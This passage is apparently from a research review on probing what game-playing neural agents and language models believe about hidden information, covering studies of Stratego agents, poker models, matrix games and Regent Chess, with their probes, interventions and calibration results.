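| Marshal rarely retreats | Stepped back without a threat | 50% | 50% |
| Marshal retreats as often as the Miner | Retreated from the Major | 50% | 50% |
| Marshal retreats as often as the Miner | Stepped back without a threat | 50% | 50% |

Each agent would need its own probe, trained without retreats. If the first agent's probe separated the histories and the second agent's did not, the difference would be hard to explain as a leftover trace of the moves.

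DeepNash would provide a check on the method. It has no recurrent memory and receives only the last 40 moves, so with its hand-written memory heuristic switched off, its inputs for the two histories would be identical after the 60 shared moves. If a probe still appeared to tell the histories apart, there would be a mistake in the experiment. Ataraxos would need different evidence because its inputs permanently record when a piece retreats from a threat, so a probe on the raw input could tell the histories apart.

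Finally, the researchers could test whether the agent uses the estimate. Suppose it has a Colonel next to the hidden piece. Attacking wins against a Miner and loses against the Marshal, so it is much more attractive when the chance of the Marshal is 11% than when it is 50%. The researchers would take the agent's memory from the history with the retreat and shift it along the probe's direction until the probe's estimate rose to 50%. If the agent then attacked about as rarely as in the other history, and a random shift of the same size had no such effect, its choice would depend on that estimate.

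Even if the probe found nothing, the agent might still have a belief. A linear probe detects only what it can read as a weighted sum of the memory's entries, and the network may store the piece's likely rank in a more complicated form.

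## Reading beliefs out of transformers that play hidden-information games, 2024–2026

An LSTM can't revisit old observations, so it has to carry forward whatever it will need later. A transformer can look back over its whole input at every step, so it could in principle play well without keeping a running estimate of anything. Since 2024, researchers have looked for beliefs in transformers too, mostly in language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text.

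Language models offer a second kind of evidence because researchers can prompt them to estimate what the opponent has. The probabilities a model writes in reply are its stated belief, and what a probe predicts from the model's activations is its decoded belief. The two often disagree, and the model's action may not be consistent with either.

### Belief states in a next-token predictor

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. They illustrate the idea with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next, but can work it out from the digits:

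| Digits seen so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The middle three columns are the observer's belief. If $\eta$ is the belief before a digit $x$ appears, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

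Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that the process produces $x$ and moves from one hidden state to another. Dividing by the denominator, which is the sum of the results, makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step, because the hidden state changes after every digit.

To predict the next digit as well as possible, a network has to weigh the hidden states by how likely they are. Three rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit, so a network could treat them alike when predicting it. But they give different predictions for the digit after next, which is certainly a 0 after 0, 1 but is a 0 only a quarter of the time after 1, 0. Shai and colleagues expected transformers to distinguish such beliefs even though training scores only the prediction of the next token (a unit of text, here a single digit).

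A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In the first experiment, the process had three hidden states and three symbols. The correct beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer to the three correct probabilities closely reproduced this fractal, even when it was fitted on 20% of the sequences and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone can't produce the pattern.

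But in that process, different beliefs also give different predictions for the next symbol, so a network that represented only its predictions would look much the same as one that represented beliefs. The second experiment used a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between beliefs in the network's activations matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. The network had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that it didn't need for predicting the next digit. The researchers could recover these distinctions only by combining the activations of all the layers, because the last layer no longer contained them in full.

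These processes follow fixed rules that no opponent can change. The argument extends to records of hidden-information games, though, because the next entry may be a player's bet or the cards they show. If $z$ is the hidden cards and $h$ is the record so far, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{next token} \mid h) = \sum_z P(\text{next token} \mid z, h)\, P(z \mid h)$$

The last factor is a belief about the hidden cards.

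### Hand strength in a small poker model

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, use this equation to argue that a transformer trained on poker records should learn such a belief. They trained an 87-million-parameter model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player no-limit hold'em. The simulated players chose actions based on their estimated chances of winning and a random personal style, which included how often they bluffed, and they didn't learn or adapt.

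The researchers first trained probes to identify a player's hand rank, such as a pair or two pair. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a small nonlinear one about 98%. But hand rank isn't hidden information, because it follows from the player's own cards and the shared cards. Also, if the activations only encode which cards are present, a nonlinear probe can learn to recognize a pair itself.

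In the second test, Kamel and colleagues masked all private cards except one player's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's equity, or chance of winning. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the labels, so they explain about 35% of the variance ($0.59^2 \approx 0.35$). The researchers conclude that the model has some internal representation of hand strength.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it falls well short of showing that the model has a belief about the opponents' cards. Equity depends heavily on cards the player can see, and Loki could roughly estimate a hand's chances without using the betting. The labels in this experiment came from simulations, and Kamel and colleagues don't specify whether those simulations dealt the opponents random cards or cards that fitted their bets. If the cards were random, the labels contain no evidence from the betting, and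 even a perfect probe would not show that the model infers anything from it.

The probe worked best in the first few layers and got worse in later ones. The researchers attribute this to the network discarding details it no longer needs for predicting the next token. An equally plausible and simpler explanation is that the probe itself was calculating equity from the cards, which are easiest to recover near the input. The researchers report no comparison with a probe on the raw cards or on an untrained network, and no intervention on the activations. Their theory also implies that a linear probe should be able to read a prediction from the belief, but the equity probe was nonlinear.

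None of their results isolates an opponent's cards. To do so, as in the proposed Stratego test, researchers would need pairs of hands that differ only in an opponent's action, such as a raise in one and a call in the other.

### Decoded and stated beliefs in language models

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested models that had learned from ordinary text: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game, with the rules and history in the prompt:

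- **Matrix games.** Two players choose between actions A and B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model isn't told.
- **A larger Kuhn poker.** Three players each receive one of 20 cards and bet over three rounds.
- **The Chameleon.** Four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in.

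The researchers saved the model's activations just before it chose an action and trained linear probes to predict the hidden facts. They also gave the model the same information and asked it directly. They compared the two in 800 trials of the matrix games, 400 of poker and 230 of The Chameleon:

| Game | What the probe had to predict | More accurate belief |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Opponent's probability of each action | Decoded |
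| Matrix games | Nash equilibrium of the game | Decoded |
| Kuhn poker | An opponent's card | Decoded |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Decoded |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated |

The result in the last case was probably poor because the researchers measured how closely the activations matched the model's own vectors for the candidate words, instead of using a trained probe.

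Some of the gap in the other rows may come from the probes' training. The probes learned from many games labeled with the correct answers, while the model had to answer without such practice. In poker, a probe could learn which cards usually go with which bets among these particular players. The probe may then supply probabilities that the model doesn't have, as in the earlier Kuhn poker example.

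Sobotka and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training the same kind of linear model on the raw facts in the prompt. It came close to the probe only when predicting the opponent's action probabilities, which are roughly the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action. It stayed near chance for the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, which both require more than a weighted sum of the facts. The language models had therefore done some useful calculation. But all three targets come from the matrix games, so the comparison doesn't establish what the poker probe was reading.

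To identify the opponent's type, the model had to decide which of two described players it was facing. When the descriptions gave each player's action probabilities, probes of the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When those probabilities also depended on whether a round was "blue" or "red", accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the players differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play, and accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing.

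Yet the larger models chose the best action most often in this hardest version. The prompts differed in several ways, so the versions aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models could evidently play well even when a linear probe couldn't read a belief about the opponent's type. They may have chosen their moves directly from past actions and payoffs.

### Updating too little

Sobotka and colleagues also checked how much the beliefs moved after each new action. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Each A should add

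$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.4} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

to the log odds of the first type, which takes a belief of 50% to 67%. If a model's belief moves only half as far in log odds, it reaches 59%.

In the early rounds, decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than stated beliefs did. The correlation between changes in the decoded beliefs and the correct changes then fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. In the matrix games, Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later.

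The models were given the whole history, so the decline can't be due to missing evidence. In the 15th round, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest for a probe to recover from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. A model that gives the middle rounds too little weight would miss a change in the opponent's habits during those rounds.

### Whether the models use these beliefs

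The researchers shifted the activations along the probe's direction to push the model towards a particular belief. In poker, for example, they pushed it towards believing that the opponent had a higher card, then checked whether its actions moved closer to those it took when the opponent really had such a card and bet accordingly.

In the matrix games this worked in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. It had almost no effect on gpt-oss in poker. In The Chameleon, where the direction again came from word vectors instead of a trained probe, none of the models did better than chance. The matrix-game result shows that the decoded belief can influence an action, but only weakly. The model may rely on a more complicated representation, only part of which the probe reads.

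A second test asked how much the models would have earned by choosing the best action for their decoded belief. Doing so would have increased the expected payoff in about 95% of matrix games. That percentage counts even very small gains, and some gain is always possible when a model gives the better action a probability below 1. The size of the gains is more informative. Llama's own play captured 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and using the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the rest.

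Sobotka and colleagues describe this as a failure to turn beliefs into actions, but two features of the matrix games suggest a simpler failure. First, the belief tested was the opponent's action probabilities, which a count of past actions approximates well. Second, the researchers drew the payoffs independently at random, so in half of such games one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A only 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A in such a game has failed to compare the payoffs, since no belief about the opponent would make A the better choice.

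The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best action, but gave B much less when B was best. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The prompt asked for only a single letter, so the models couldn't write down their reasoning first. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap returned with three.

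### Stated beliefs against the equilibrium

Because Sobotka and colleagues compared most beliefs with the truth, a sensible belief could still score badly when the opponent held an unlikely card. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) instead compared beliefs with those that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium computed with a version of CFR. Three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, played Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and small versions of Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and Dark Hex. After each action, the models stated a belief about the hidden state in response to a separate prompt.

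The researchers measured the total variation distance between the stated and correct beliefs:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

In Kuhn poker, a responder who holds the Queen and sees a bet should give the King a probability of 3/4, so an answer of 1/2 is at a distance of 0.25. When the models had no memory of earlier hands, their average distances over all five games were between 0.250 and 0.288. This was better than spreading the probability evenly, which would have given a distance of about 0.34. But it was worse than ignoring the opponent's actions and always stating the probabilities from the start of the game, which would have given between 0.17 and 0.23.

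The models' actions fitted their stated beliefs only loosely. The models put between 39% and 53% of their probability on an action that was best given the stated belief, compared with 36% to 38% for choosing at random. Some models barely responded to the game. In Kuhn poker, OLMo made the same choice whenever it had the same legal actions, whatever card it held. Where the models did respond to their situation, Qwen's actions matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often.

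The fixed actions came partly from the set-up, in which the models always gave their most likely reply. Of the 46 combinations of model, game and opponent that could show completely fixed play, 16 did. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, that number fell to 5, while the results on beliefs stayed about the same.

Kingston and colleagues avoid calling the mismatch a failure to use internal beliefs. The prompt for the belief described an opponent that nobody could exploit, but the prompt for the action described no particular opponent, so a model could reasonably have assumed different opponents when answering them. The standard is also wrong for games against one of the four opponents, which always bet, so its bets revealed nothing.

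### Confident captures in chess with a hidden royal piece

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested stated beliefs in Regent Chess, a variant in which each player has a secret royal piece and wins by capturing the opponent's. The king starts as the royal piece, but from the fourth turn the player can secretly pass that status to another piece, and can do so again later. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

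The main result concerns captures of pieces to which the model had given a probability of at least 50%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was right in none of 22 such captures in the first set of games and one of 40 in the second. Other models did better in smaller samples:

| Model | Correct confident captures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3%–8.6% |
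| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4.0%–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, limit of 4,096 tokens | 7 of 24 | 14.9%–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, limit of 16,384 tokens | 4 of 10 | 16.8%–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 21.5%–78.5% |

Flash-Lite was clearly overconfident, but a better player might not have found the royal piece either. Joshi reports that no method tested, including a hand-built tracker, reliably beat an even guess once the royal status could move. The opponent, a simple program, timed most transfers at random. It also tended to move the status away when its royal piece was attacked, so a piece that was open to capture was unlikely to be royal. A player who knew this would rarely have been confident that such a piece was royal.

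Most of Flash-Lite's captures had little to do with its stated belief about where the royal piece was. On turns when it had named at least two possible squares, 74% of its captures were on a square it hadn't named. In one game it gave one square a 70% probability and another 20%, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was the royal one.

### How far the result depends on the model and the set-up

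Joshi then repeated the work with newer models and a rebuilt test. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, scores every square the model names, not only those where it makes a capture. The error for a square is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the royal piece is there and 0 otherwise. With 16 pieces left, putting 70% on a wrong square gives an error of 0.49, and an even guess of 1/16 gives 0.004. The table shows the model's average error minus that of an even guess, so positive numbers are worse than guessing:

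| Model | Set-up | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Original | +0.053 | +0.033 to +0.071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Rebuilt, same day | +0.010 | −0.004 to +0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Rebuilt, separate run | +0.024 | +0.011 to +0.036 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Rebuilt | −0.013 | −0.016 to −0.011 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Rebuilt | −0.013 | −0.016 to −0.009 |
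| GPT-5.6 | Similar to the rebuilt one | −0.007 | −0.011 to −0.003 |

The rebuilt set-up changed several things at once, including asking for the move and the belief separately and letting the model think first, so it's unclear which change reduced the error. The newer models did slightly better than an even guess. The sizes of the differences aren't directly comparable, because the newer models named about eight squares per turn and Flash-Lite named between four and five. The figure of one in 62 therefore comes from one weak model in one set-up and is little evidence about language models in general.

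The newer models also acted on their confident beliefs more consistently. Joshi looked at turns when the model could have won immediately by capturing the royal piece. Gemini 3.7 Flash assigned the correct piece a probability of at least 50% on only about a fifth of these turns, but when it did, it made the capture in 65 of 70 cases in one set of games. Flash-Lite had made the capture in one of six such cases in the original games. These counts cover only turns when the capture would have won, so they don't show how often the newer models' confident captures were right.

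### What carries over to agents trained by self-play

Ataraxos's networks are transformers, so researchers could apply the same methods to them. Its belief network learned by prediction, much as a language model does, but its move network learned from the results of games. Training on results rewards estimating a hidden piece only when the estimate helps the network choose a move or predict the result. The argument that prediction favours a full belief is therefore weaker for the move network.

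The gap between belief and action may also be smaller in agents trained by self-play. Llama learned mainly from text and was not trained to win these matrix games, so its activations could contain a good estimate of the opponent's habits that hardly affected which letter it chose. Self-play directly rewards better moves, so training is more likely to connect a useful estimate to the choice of move. A self-play agent might hold a less complete belief than a language model but make better use of it. None of these studies tests that prediction.

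An agent that outputs only moves doesn't state its beliefs. Probes and interventions can still work, and in a small game researchers can compare the results with an exact answer. They could train one transformer by self-play on Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and another only to predict the next action in the first one's games. Both would receive the same betting sequences, and Bayes' rule would give the correct belief after every bet. Fitting Shai and colleagues' linear map to each network would show how much of that belief comes from learning to predict and how much from learning to win.
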